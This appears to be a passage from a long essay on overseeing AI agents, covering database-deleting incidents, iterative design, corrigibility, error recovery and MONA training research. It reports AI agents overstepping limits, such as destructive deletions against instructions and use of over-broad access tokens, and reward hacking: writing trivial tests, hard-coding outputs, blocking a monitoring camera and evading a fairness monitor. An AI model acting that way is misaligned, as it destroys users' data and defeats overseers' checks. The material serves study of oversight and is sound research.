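In February 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, issued a command that deleted the production database of Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs online courses. He describes the accident in detail in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026). He was using the agent with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure according to a written description. Terraform records what it has already built in a state file. Fortune (2026) traced the accident to a small mistake in setting up a new laptop. The state file was still on the old one.

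1. At about 10 p.m. the agent began to deploy a new website. Without the state file, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and started building duplicates. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped it.
2. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied the Terraform folder over from his old computer and pointed the agent to it. He didn't notice when the agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform.
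3. The agent had trouble deleting the duplicates one by one. It announced that it would run Terraform's "destroy" command instead, because this would be cleaner and simpler. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it go ahead.

The command deleted the network, the servers and the database, which held two and a half years of homework and projects. It also deleted the automatic backups.

Grigorev had some warning signs. The agent had advised him to keep the new website separate from the course platform, and he had overruled it to save perhaps $5–10 a month. The list of duplicates showed that Terraform's records no longer matched what existed. The agent also named the destructive command before running it. But the same command would have been harmless with the other state file, so he couldn't tell from its wording alone what it would delete.

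Grigorev discovered the loss quickly, when he found the course platform offline, but this didn't help much because he already had no way to recover the data himself. Amazon's support staff then found a backup that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone had 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself. He also keeps backups that Terraform does not control, and a nightly routine restores one to check that it works.

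### When trial and error fails

In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. John Wentworth, who wrote the post about an overseer reading an AI's thoughts, argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that humanity probably survives if AI alignment can proceed this way. He concludes that catastrophe is most likely in worlds where this process fails, and that people who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on those worlds.

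He mentions two widely discussed ways it could break down. AI capabilities might jump so suddenly that the first system to make the jump has to be right the first time, because there would be almost no time to recover from a mistake. Or an AI might behave well in order to deceive its overseers, in which case the AI controls how long detection takes.

Wentworth's examples don't depend on a cunning AI. A software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, the software fails silently, and customers are no better off. Wentworth believes that training an AI on people's ratings of its behaviour has the same effect, because it rewards whatever the raters overlook. The training may fix some problems, but it makes the rest harder to see, which lengthens the detection delay.

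Sometimes people don't know what to look for. In another example, an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that works perfectly in every test, and nobody thinks to ask whether it can easily be turned into a bomb. Leaded petrol is a historical case. It made engines run more smoothly, but a test would have had to run for decades on a large scale to reveal the harm. Governments eventually banned it, but too late for the people who had already breathed in the lead.

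One objection is that real organisations constantly hide their problems, yet humanity has survived. Wentworth answers that wiping out the species was hard with twentieth-century human capabilities.

Max Harms gave a longer reply in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). He imagines an AI comparable to a thousand very clever people working together, kept under strict security and imperfectly trained to accept correction. Wentworth is sure that its developers would fail to make it reliably correctable through step-by-step improvement, and Harms gives them about an 11% chance of success. Harms assumes a 25% chance of doom from a sudden jump in capabilities, 50% from deception and 70% from confusion about the goal, and treats the three as independent (0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.11).

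Harms argues that attentive developers could notice a jump and pause, and that an AI trained to report its own flaws would help expose them. Wentworth replied in the comments that such training rewards text that sounds like a search for flaws, and can't directly reward the search itself. In his view, people who measure something easy in place of something hard are usually wrong about how the two are related. Harms's numbers are guesses, as he admits, but he is right that the original essay, which shows what failure would look like, doesn't prove iteration must fail. How often problems stay hidden for longer than the recovery window is an empirical question that the essay's examples can't answer.

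David Collingridge described a related problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The dilemma also applies to leaded petrol, because refineries and car makers had built their products around it by the time the evidence of harm was strong.

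The recovery window closes immediately in Wentworth's worst cases but gradually in Collingridge's, as with Lindblom's one-way streets, which soon gain supporters. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that remain easy to correct, rather than trying to forecast better. This lengthens the recovery window but doesn't change the detection delay.

### Rules about kinds of action

Premise 1 is that oversight aims at a good outcome for the whole task, but some oversight has a more modest aim. A company can forbid its agent to delete anything without a backup, spend above a limit, or do anything that can't be undone. To enforce these rules, the engineer only has to recognise what kind of action the agent is proposing.

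The backup rule would have limited the damage from the text setting. It would not have stopped the agent at step 9, because choosing a setting deletes nothing, but it would have required a copy of the old database at step 40. When the garbled names appeared on invoices three weeks later, the engineer could have recovered the originals from that copy, without anyone having had to anticipate a problem with accents. The migration might still fail under such rules, since an agent can follow them for all forty steps without doing anything useful. The rules limit how bad the outcome can be, and premise 1 is too strong for that purpose.

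Writing a rule against destructive commands into an agent's instructions is not enough to enforce it. In April 2026 an agent trying to fix a mismatch in login credentials in a test environment deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, which hosted the data, explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found an access token on the user's computer that gave it far more power than the job required. A narrower token would have blocked the deletion whatever the agent decided.

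Recent formal work on corrigibility (an AI's openness to correction and shutdown) builds a rule of this kind into the agent's goals. The agent has five objectives, in strict order of priority: defer to its overseer, keep its off switch working, tell the truth, keep its actions reversible, and pursue its task. The reversibility test covers one step ahead. It measures how much the proposed action would reduce the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals, compared with doing nothing.

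At step 40, for example, waiting would leave the engineer able to return to the old system, copy the names again or answer an auditor's questions about the original records. Deleting the only copy of the old database would make all three impossible, so the deletion fails the check. Finishing the migration cannot make up for this, because the task ranks below reversibility. If a tested backup exists elsewhere, all three remain possible and the deletion passes. The check doesn't require anyone to estimate how the whole run will end. The same work proves that no procedure can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will ever do something catastrophic, but checks over a limited number of steps are feasible.

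### Objections to the reversibility test

People have to predict whether an action is reversible, and they sometimes get it wrong. Grigorev believed that his automatic backups would survive the deletion of his database. Railway's customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on the company's website, but the same deletion was immediate if a program requested it. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer who had lost data on 13 April learned of this difference only when asking for the data back.

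A loss that seems permanent can also turn out to be recoverable. PocketOS at first had to fall back on a three-month-old backup, but Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reported that Railway later restored the deleted data. Abdelwahab writes that Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours, however the request is made.

Still, predicting whether one deletion can be undone is much easier than predicting how a forty-step migration will end. The engineer can test it first by deleting a database of dummy records the same way and trying to restore it.

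An agent that puts reversibility strictly above its task will never copy the records if copying carries a one-in-a-million risk of permanent loss and doing nothing carries none. In practice somebody has to set a tolerance, and small losses within it can add up. If each step may remove up to 5% of the remaining options, forty steps can leave as little as 13% (0.95^40 ≈ 0.129). Similarly, a $50 limit per purchase allows an agent to spend $2,000 in forty purchases.

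Even the rule against deleting without a backup can fail like this. Suppose the company keeps seven nightly backups. Each night the system adds a new copy and deletes the oldest, which seems harmless because seven copies remain. But a week after the names were damaged, all seven copies contain the damage. The engineer can prevent this by comparing each step with the start of the run as well as with the step before, and keeping one copy of the original until she is satisfied with the result. However, restoring that copy becomes less useful as customers keep changing their records.

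Doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline either. If the agent holds back a security fix because the fix can't be undone, an intruder may copy the whole database, which is also irreversible.

### Whether agents recover from early errors

Even a long recovery window helps little if an agent never goes back to its mistakes. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, describes a "no-recovery bottleneck" in which most current designs have limited ability to detect and roll back an error once the agent is in a wrong state deep into a long task.

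The phrase comes from Pushkin and Abbé, who used it for something narrower. They ran Checkers Jumping with a separate call to the model for every move. Each call received the rules and the current board but no history, so if the model wrote down the new board incorrectly, the next call had no earlier board to check it against. Most of o4-mini's errors were of this kind, typically one piece missing from a long row of the same colour. An agent that remembered the previous board could have caught many of them by counting the pieces.

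The errors were also concentrated on a few hard moves, where o4-mini was wrong more than half the time. A majority vote among several answers doesn't help on those moves. If each answer is right 40% of the time and the wrong answers agree, a vote among three is right 35% of the time and a vote among 101 only about 2%. Pushkin and Abbé instead had the model write out the next eight moves whenever its answers disagreed, starting from both the current board and the previous one, and then took a vote on the results. With twelve pieces a side, this raised success from 16% to 56%. The bottleneck therefore came largely from running each step in isolation, so it is weak evidence about agents that keep a history. Albayaydh and colleagues themselves report that the evaluation group METR attributes the growing length of tasks that agents can complete mainly to better reliability and error recovery.

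In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that answered questions by following links through a database of facts. Agents that chose each link by its immediate appeal often took a wrong turn at the first step and seldom recovered. Those that simulated a few steps ahead recovered much more often, but every strategy failed when the researchers forced the agent to take the wrong turn at the start. The experiments mostly used a small model from 2024, so they are weak evidence of how often today's best agents would go wrong.

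The most direct test, *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), used stronger models. Researchers collected 619 failed runs by six agents that operate a desktop computer, in tasks that took more than 60 steps on average. They identified the decisive mistake in each run, replayed the run to a point between 0 and 25 steps after it, and let the same agent continue from there. In one task, an agent skipped seven real payment records at step 14 and made up the charges. The invented figures went into a saved memo and, fifty steps later, into a draft post, so correcting only the post would have left the memo wrong.

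More than 80% of the decisive mistakes were errors of perception, planning or deciding when to stop, which produced no error message. These mistakes stayed hidden for a median of 17 steps, and 60% became apparent only at the final step. The table gives the share of runs that the three strongest agents rescued without help.

| Agent | Right after the mistake | 10 steps later | 15 steps later | 20 steps later | 25 steps later |
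|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 26% | 21% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29% | 22% | 19% | 18% | 0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 17% | 10% | 9% | 6% | 0% |

The agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots, so they could no longer see the original evidence 25 steps after a mistake. This probably explains much of the drop to zero, although the damage had also had more time to spread.

These rates understate how well agents recover in general. Hu and colleagues started from failed runs and defined the decisive mistake as one that the agent never undid, so their sample leaves out mistakes that agents noticed and fixed. GPT 5.5 completed 85% of the tasks when it started afresh, and its row in the table is based on only 27 failures. The results do show that a strong agent that has missed a mistake once is unlikely to find it later without help.

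An overseer who keeps the full record of a run can help the agent recover, and may do more good by tracing a mistake to its source than by only saying that one occurred. Across the three strongest agents, 18% of runs recovered without a hint. Telling the agent that it had made an error somewhere raised this to 24%, and also telling it where the error was and of what kind raised it to 37%. Even then, most runs failed. In tasks where the mistake lay in an earlier application, the more detailed hint sent agents back to the right application 93% of the time, but only about one in ten of the runs that returned there succeeded.

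Training can improve recovery from mistakes, within limits. Hu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on thousands of examples of successful repairs, and the share of its own failures that it rescued rose from 0.35% to 10.33%. Training on successful runs without mistakes left the rate at 0.35%. Even the model trained on repairs rescued no failures when twenty or more steps had passed since the mistake.

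## Training an agent on approval of single steps

Agents seldom repair mistakes they have already missed once, so it would be better if training did not teach them harmful plans. Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach such plans because it credits an early step with all the reward that follows, including reward the overseer would have withheld if she had understood how the agent earned it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method that removes this credit. The agent learns from each step's immediate reward and from the overseer's rating of how useful she expects the step to be later, but never from what actually happens later.

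MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The overseer's foresight is the only long-range planning the training rewards, so MONA is a good test of how much foresight she needs.

### Two training objectives

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent in state sᵢ learns to choose the action aᵢ that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ·r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²·r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …],

where E stands for the expected value over everything that may follow. Under MONA it maximises only

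rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the foresight approval. The overseer sets rᴬ by rating the step's expected usefulness without seeing its result.

Suppose the agent builds a rehearsal copy of the database at step 10, which earns no immediate reward. Ordinary training gives the agent credit for this step if runs with a rehearsal succeed more often than runs without one. Under MONA, the credit depends on whether the engineer expects the rehearsal to help, and not on whether the migration succeeds thirty steps later.

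Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the reward she could expect by finishing the task herself, the trained agent does at least as well as she would, so she does not have to be a perfect planner. Suppose she would succeed 70% of the time after copying the records in batches and 60% after copying them all at once. If she normally picks between the two at random, she succeeds 65% of the time from that point. An agent trained on accurate forecasts of her results always copies in batches and succeeds at least 70% of the time.

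### Multi-step reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the system's designers would not want if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues call it multi-step when the undesired strategy spans several steps, at least two of which are each needed for the high total reward but not enough on their own.

Suppose the agent writes the acceptance tests for the migration at step 12 and copies the records at step 22. Leaving accented names out of the tests gains it nothing at step 12. Copying those names carelessly at step 22 would fail a thorough test, but with the weaker tests it earns full marks for less work. Ordinary training passes the high score at step 22 back to step 12, so the agent gradually learns to write weaker tests. MONA doesn't pass the score back, even if the engineer never notices what is wrong with the tests.

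MONA does not protect against an agent that can mislead its overseer in a single step. If the agent can persuade the overseer to overrate an action when she rates it, training will reward the agent for doing so.

### An agent that writes its own tests

Farquhar and colleagues built a two-step programming task to study training an agent on approval of single steps. The agent was Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. The problems were short Python exercises, 649 for training and 500 for evaluation.

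1. The agent read a problem and wrote ten tests for it. Another copy of the model scored each test for whether its input was valid and its expected output correct. It did not score whether the tests covered the problem well.
2. The agent then wrote a program. Its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for each character of code.

Both training methods used the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary reinforcement learning let the reward for the program influence how the agent wrote tests.

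After 300 to 400 training steps, the ordinary agent was already writing narrower tests than the MONA agent. For an exercise on capitalising the first and last letter of each word, it tested only single words or an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences. After about 500 steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Later in training, it switched to programs that always returned the same constant.

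The ordinary agent earned the higher measured reward, but the MONA agent's programs did better on thorough tests that neither agent had seen. This pattern held across ten training runs for each method. Both agents tried the hack during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it. Both also received feedback on each step, so that feedback alone was not enough to prevent the hack.

The overseer's foresight was poor here because her stand-in ignored coverage. That did little harm because the model already tended to write somewhat varied tests, and MONA gave it no incentive to stop. The experiment is also a little artificial because the researchers had to tell the model to act as a bad programmer. It was otherwise too good at the exercises for training to improve it, and they believe the instruction affected what it explored.

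A second experiment used simulated loan applications. Ordinary training produced an agent whose decisions depended on applicants' nationality, despite a monitor meant to prevent this, while training with MONA did not produce such an agent.

### Noisy foresight in a gridworld

The third experiment tested the overseer's foresight directly. In a simulated world called Camera Dropbox, an agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. It earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every move, with a limit of 50 moves. The designers want it to deliver one box. A camera monitors the hole and ends the run when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box, deliver both boxes undetected and collect 2 points.

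Farquhar and colleagues first calculated the best policy for an agent that delivers one box and stops. They used the value of each state under this policy as the approval, which gave them an overseer with perfect foresight. To make her foresight worse, they added normally distributed random errors to the approval, with an adjustable standard deviation ε. They also varied the optimisation horizon, which is the number of steps of reward the agent took into account. A horizon of 1 is MONA, and a horizon of 50 is ordinary reinforcement learning.

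With perfect foresight, the one-step agent delivered a single box. As the horizon grew, the agent became more likely to block the camera. With noisier foresight, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job well. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon still let it perform strongly without hacking.

Noise hurts a one-step agent so much because the states it compares can differ very little in value. Suppose one move brings the agent closer to delivering a box and another takes it one square further away. The second move adds about two moves to the delivery, so the resulting states differ in value by only 0.02. If the ratings have independent errors with ε = 0.01, the better move gets the higher rating about 92% of the time. With ε = 0.1, this falls to 56%.

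Suppose the agent can deliver one box in six moves, but needs sixteen to block the camera and deliver both. A horizon of six lets it count the full point for the first box, so an error of 0.1 matters much less. A horizon of sixteen also lets it count the second point, which makes the hack worthwhile. Any horizon from six to fifteen would give the developers a useful agent with no reason to hack.

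But developers would have to know where this range ends. In a version with four partly transparent boxes, Farquhar and colleagues varied how many boxes it took to block the camera. The more boxes it took, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. Developers of a real agent don't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

An agent trained without any approval needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but it avoided hacking better than an agent with very noisy approval (ε = 0.9). Approval based on bad foresight can therefore be less safe than no approval, probably because large random errors sometimes make a position on the way to blocking the camera look valuable.

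These results support part of the claim that step-by-step oversight needs predictability. Here, poor foresight reduces performance at a short horizon, and lengthening the horizon to recover that performance can reduce safety. But the overseer's errors were random noise around correct values. She never misunderstood the task or mistook the hack for good work. Real people's errors are likely to be more systematic.

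### Approval from a learned overseer

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the calculated approval with a learned one. Heath trained two classifiers on example runs, one to predict whether a move would lead to the intended behaviour and the other to predict whether it would lead to the hack. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities. The first two rows of the table come from data that the original researchers released, and the third comes from Heath's best run with a learned overseer.

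| Training | Hacked the camera | Did the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

Heath's experiment is weak evidence that the imperfect overseer lowered performance without bringing the hacking back. The agent with learned approval trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most settings only once. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought the hacking back.

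### Approval based on real results

The engineer could improve her foresight by letting the agent finish several runs from step 12 and rating the tests it wrote by how those runs ended. VinePPO estimated the value of steps this way, with good results in mathematics.

This would undo MONA's protection. If the agent's weak tests lead to high scores at step 22, the completed runs score well, and she rates the weak tests highly. Farquhar and colleagues tried a milder version on the loan task. A frozen copy of the model, which no longer learned, completed each run, and the result served as the approval. Nationality again influenced the decisions. The agent could no longer coordinate with its later self, but it could still learn to influence the frozen copy.

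They describe a range of ways to construct the approval. In the safest, the engineer predicts how she would finish the task herself and rates a step by how much it would help her. This is very restrictive because the agent gets no credit for any plan she couldn't carry out. She could instead predict how useful the step will be if the agent continues, which allows plans that she can evaluate but couldn't have devised. Or she could delegate the prediction to a research team or a prediction market. These may forecast more accurately, but a market's forecast could correctly predict that weak tests will lead to a high score and still not show that the score would be undeserved. At the other extreme, she waits for the real outcome and credits each step accordingly, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

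A more accurate forecast is therefore not always better for oversight. The engineer wants a good migration, but completed runs show only the measured score. If a hack can raise the score without improving the migration, a forecaster who predicts the score perfectly will recommend the hack.

### Choosing the size of a step

MONA leaves the agent free to do anything within a single step, so the size of a step matters. In the programming task, for example, the agent could still cheat in one step by writing a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to use the largest unit of work they can evaluate accurately, as long as it is safely smaller than any unit that could do unacceptable damage by itself.

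For the migration, "copy the accounts table and compare the row counts" might be about the right size for a step. "Complete the migration" would be far too large, because the agent could carry out a whole plan for passing weak tests within that one step. A single keystroke would be too small to evaluate sensibly. For a very capable agent, there may be no suitable step size, because even a short step could do serious harm.

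The larger drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies its overseer fails to appreciate. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled top players and at first looked like a blunder. People recognised only after the game that "Move 37" had been brilliant. An overseer rating each move by its apparent usefulness would probably have marked it down. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would have made such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn.

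In Go, giving up Move 37 would bring very little benefit, because the rules define winning exactly and the agent can't earn an undeserved win. When the measure of success is unreliable, the overseer may be unable to tell whether a strategy that nobody understands is a brilliant discovery or a hack. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, for which they considered closer monitoring sufficient. They proposed it for much more capable systems.

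### Objections to short-sighted training

A short training horizon does not guarantee a short-sighted agent. Richard Ngo questioned the value of such training in 2020, and Farquhar and colleagues cite his worry that a model may learn to plan internally anyway. This could happen because the engineer rates a step by what she expects it to lead to, so an agent that predicts the future well will also predict her ratings better. Training could then strengthen goals that concern the future, for as long as pursuing them also earns good ratings. In an unfamiliar situation, pursuing them might no longer earn good ratings, and the agent might take an irreversible step before a bad rating could correct it. MONA removes one source of such goals, the reward for successful long-range plans, but it doesn't check whether the agent has them.

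Another objection is that rating steps may be much harder than judging results. Suppose the agent emails the billing company to ask which text format its program expects. In ordinary training, nobody has to rate the email, because the agent gets credit for asking if the answer later prevents a failure. Under MONA, the engineer has to recognise the question as useful when the agent sends it, and rate it above a hundred other sensible-sounding questions that wouldn't help. If she has not followed the first twenty steps closely, she might have to repeat much of the agent's work before she could tell the difference. The problem is worst for steps meant only to gather information.

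There are two reasonable replies. First, evaluating a proposal is usually easier than coming up with it, especially if the agent explains its reasons or other AI systems help the engineer check them. But a persuasive explanation also makes single-step hacking easier. Second, a small error in a rating may do less damage than a small error in a final score. An agent trained on the final score can learn forty coordinated steps that exploit one error at the end, while an agent trained on ratings gets credit for each of those steps only if the engineer approves it separately. This advantage weakens if she makes the same mistake at every step, for instance because she wrongly believes the agent's overall plan is sound.

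### Step labels in mathematics

Most research on step-level feedback has been about accuracy in mathematics, where a step is a line of reasoning and seldom does any harm. In the best-known early result, OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) used about 800,000 human labels of individual steps to train a process reward model. For each of 500 competition problems, a language model wrote 1,860 solutions and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. The chosen solution was correct for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained only on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer.

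The people who labelled these steps needed almost no foresight. They judged whether a line was correct and reasonable, which a competent reader can often tell from the lines before it. A correct line may still not lead to a solution, so the label is not a forecast. Few steps in the database migration could be labelled this way. The text setting at step 9, for example, is a mistake only because of what the names contain and what happens to them later.

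DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts when it described its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. It gave three reasons. First, it is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to determine whether a step is correct, because labels from AI models were not good enough and human labels are too expensive to collect at scale. Third, a language model trained against a learned reward model ends up exploiting the reward model's errors, so developers have to keep retraining the reward model. DeepSeek found process reward models useful for choosing among finished answers, but not enough to justify the extra computation. It trained R1's reasoning mainly on simple checks of the final answer.

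DeepSeek's experience is compatible with OpenAI's result. Lightman and colleagues used their reward model to select from solutions that another model had already written, whereas DeepSeek was considering training a model to score well on one. Training exposes a reward model's errors far more than selection does, because the language model can change its behaviour to exploit them.

In 2026 the case for step labels is still strongest where people or programs can check a step on its own. In mathematics, *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis, reports that learning to recognise correct solutions took about 4.8 times as many examples with only final labels as with step labels. In agent tasks, methods such as PGPO avoid the labelling problem by calculating each step's credit from the results of many runs. This can make training more efficient, but it bases the feedback on measured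 outcomes, which MONA forbids. A process reward model trained on such credit may therefore learn to approve the early steps of a hack.

### When final results contain enough information

A learner that gets feedback only on final results can often work out how much each step contributed, if it has enough varied data. Suppose a task consists of two choices, first A or B and then C or D, and each choice adds a fixed amount to the total score. Runs with A and C score 0.9, runs with A and D score 0.6, and runs with B and C score 0.7. C must then be worth 0.3 more than D, and A must be worth 0.2 more than B. The learner can also predict that B and D would score 0.4, although it has never seen that combination.

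Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved a general version. Their learner receives a fixed collection of runs with only the total reward of each. It finds the step rewards that best fit these totals and then uses them as if someone had supplied them. When it estimates the value of a policy this way, its error is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n).

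H is the number of steps, n is the number of runs, |R| is the number of reward functions the learner considers, and δ is the small probability that the guarantee fails. C measures how well the data cover the policy. It is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes some action in some state and how often that state-action pair appears in the data.

The power of H matters most here. If tasks become twice as long and C stays the same, eight times as many runs are enough to keep this bound about the same. That is a lot of data, but far less than if the requirement doubled with every additional step. This growth is polynomial rather than exponential, and in this sense learning from final results is not fundamentally harder than learning from step rewards.

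The guarantee depends heavily on coverage. Suppose the data come from an agent that chose between two options by coin toss at each of forty steps, and the best policy always takes the first option. If the state at each step does not depend on earlier choices, every action of the best policy appears in half the runs, so C is 2. The learner does not need data containing the complete sequence of forty correct choices, which would appear only once in about a trillion runs.

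A language model's state, however, is usually all the text so far, which includes every earlier choice. Data that cover the last step must then cover the whole sequence, so C rises from 2 to 2^40. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for models that write one token at a time, their coverage measure essentially becomes coverage of whole runs. The theorem is therefore much more reassuring for a robot whose state a few measurements can describe than for an agent with a long history of commands.

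It also compares reporting the same reward at every step with reporting only the total. If the migration earns 1 for a good ending and nothing before that, the true step rewards are 39 zeros and one final number. A learner that receives all forty gets no more information than one that receives the total. An engineer who warns at step 9 that the text setting will cause trouble provides a different kind of information, which this theorem does not show to be unnecessary.

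### Advantages and Q-values as step rewards

Jia and colleagues also studied step scores that do look ahead. They prove that the advantage function of any policy, even a bad one, can serve as the step reward without changing which policy is best. As in the match of 101 rounds, a policy's advantages add up to its gain in expected reward over the policy they are measured against, so the policy with the largest total also has the largest expected reward.

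Q-values do not have this property. In the earlier choice of text setting, the new setting is worth 1 if the agent converts the stored names next and 0 otherwise. Suppose the old setting is worth 0.6, and the policy used for scoring always keeps the old setting and never converts names.

| Plan | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old setting, then anything | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
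| New setting, then convert names | 1.0 | 0 + 1.0 = 1.0 | −0.6 + 1.0 = 0.4 |

An agent trained to maximise the sum of Q-values would keep the old setting, because it collects the expected 0.6 twice. An agent trained on the sum of advantages would choose the new setting. The theorem in Jia and colleagues' paper shows that using Q-values in this way can lose at least a third of the highest possible reward.

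So an overseer may rate steps usefully even if she has a poor idea of how the agent should finish. But this works only if the agent adds up the ratings over the whole run. In this example, a MONA agent counts only the first rating when it chooses the text setting. The new setting has an advantage of −0.6 and the old one has 0, so the agent keeps the old one. Switching from Q-values to advantages doesn't help, since both rank the options at a single step the same way.

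A longer horizon keeps the overseer's poor foresight from limiting the agent, but it also allows multi-step hacking. Advantages don't prevent this if they come from a flawed score. They preserve the best policy for whatever reward the developers measure, so if writing weak tests earns the most reward, the advantages will lead the agent to write weak tests too.

### The 2026 separation result

Guo argues that the two kinds of feedback still differ substantially in a somewhat different task, where the learner has to judge whether a chain of reasoning reaches the right answer. In one version the learner gets a label for each of the n steps, and in the other it gets only a label for the final answer. By Guo's theorem, learning from final-answer labels alone takes about n/ln n times as many examples, which is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100.

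The gap exists only under a condition Guo calls chain non-redundancy, which requires at least two possible reasoners that give the same answers equally often but differ in their intermediate steps. For example, two migration agents might both succeed 80% of the time, one prone to bad text settings and the other to bad copying. Only step labels would show where each agent's faults lie. Most realistic collections of models probably meet this condition. If the intermediate steps carry no extra information, the gap shrinks to a constant factor.

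Guo's result is compatible with that of Jia and colleagues, who allow for a difference that grows as a power of the number of steps, because n/ln n grows more slowly than n. The settings also differ. Jia and colleagues consider learning a policy from rewards, while Guo considers learning a verifier from labels that mark each step as correct or incorrect. When step labels add information, they can reduce the data needed by a large factor, even if learning from final labels alone is still feasible.

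Guo's theorem should be read with some caution. For T examples, the thesis gives an upper limit of d·n·ln(T/n)/T on the error with step labels and a lower limit of d·n·ln(T)/T with final labels, where d measures how complicated the possible reasoners are. The two limits differ only by a logarithmic factor, so they don't by themselves imply a ratio of n/ln n. For a typical language model, d is also so large that the limits are too loose to be informative at practical amounts of data, as Guo accepts.

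The ratio measured on mathematics problems is better evidence. For an average of 14.3 steps, the formula predicts a ratio of 5.4, or about 4.1 after allowing for label errors. The observed ratio was 4.8, which is reasonably close, but here too, people can judge whether each step is correct without seeing how the solution ends.

### What poor foresight costs

The kind of errors an overseer makes determines whether her poor foresight reduces performance or safety. If her errors are random, a MONA agent mostly wastes effort, as in the gridworld. If she gives unfamiliar steps low ratings because she knows she can't foresee their effects, the agent learns to avoid such steps and misses some good ones. Both outcomes reduce performance, and they lead to a safety problem mainly if the developers compensate by lengthening the horizon too far.

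Confident, consistent errors in the engineer's ratings are dangerous even at a horizon of one step. Suppose the agent can choose among 100 actions. She rates 95 of them accurately, none higher than 0.8, and rates the other five at 0.9 even though they are harmful. A fully trained agent will always choose one of those five. Her average accuracy matters less than whether any harmful action gets her highest rating, and training makes the agent better at finding such actions.

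The text setting at step 9 is a milder case. The engineer sees no difference between the faulty setting and a sound one, so her ratings favor neither, and an agent trained with MONA would pick one by chance. Ordinary training on practice copies could correct the fault without anyone having foreseen it, provided that the final check included accented names. If the agent wrote that check itself, ordinary training could instead teach it to omit accented names from the check. Developers choosing between the two methods therefore need to judge whether an agent could do more harm by exploiting errors in the engineer's forecasts or errors in the final score.

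## Whether the early part of an agent's run reveals failure

While the agent is working, the engineer can watch for signs that the run is going wrong, then stop it, restart it or take over. This is easier than rating every step by its expected usefulness, but it helps only if the signs appear early enough for her intervention to make a difference. In 2026 several groups of researchers tested how early the signs appear, and their main results seem to conflict.

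### Confidence halfway through a run

The most discouraging result comes from Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*. They tested five language models whose weights anyone can download on 646 questions from three benchmarks, giving each model a search engine and a tool for reading web pages. BrowseComp asks for facts that are deliberately hard to find online, BrowseComp-zh does the same in Chinese, and Humanity's Last Exam asks expert-level questions. Each model attempted each question eight times, with up to 80 searches or page visits per attempt.

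At every step, the model rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues also calculated four signals from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. One was perplexity, which is high when those probabilities are low. They calculated each signal's AUROC separately for every model and benchmark, then averaged the 15 results.

At the end of a run, stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal exceeded 0.60, and even 90% of the way through, all were below 0.70. Using the lowest confidence so far instead of the latest raised the halfway figure only to 0.62. Classifiers that combined all five signals did no better than confidence alone.

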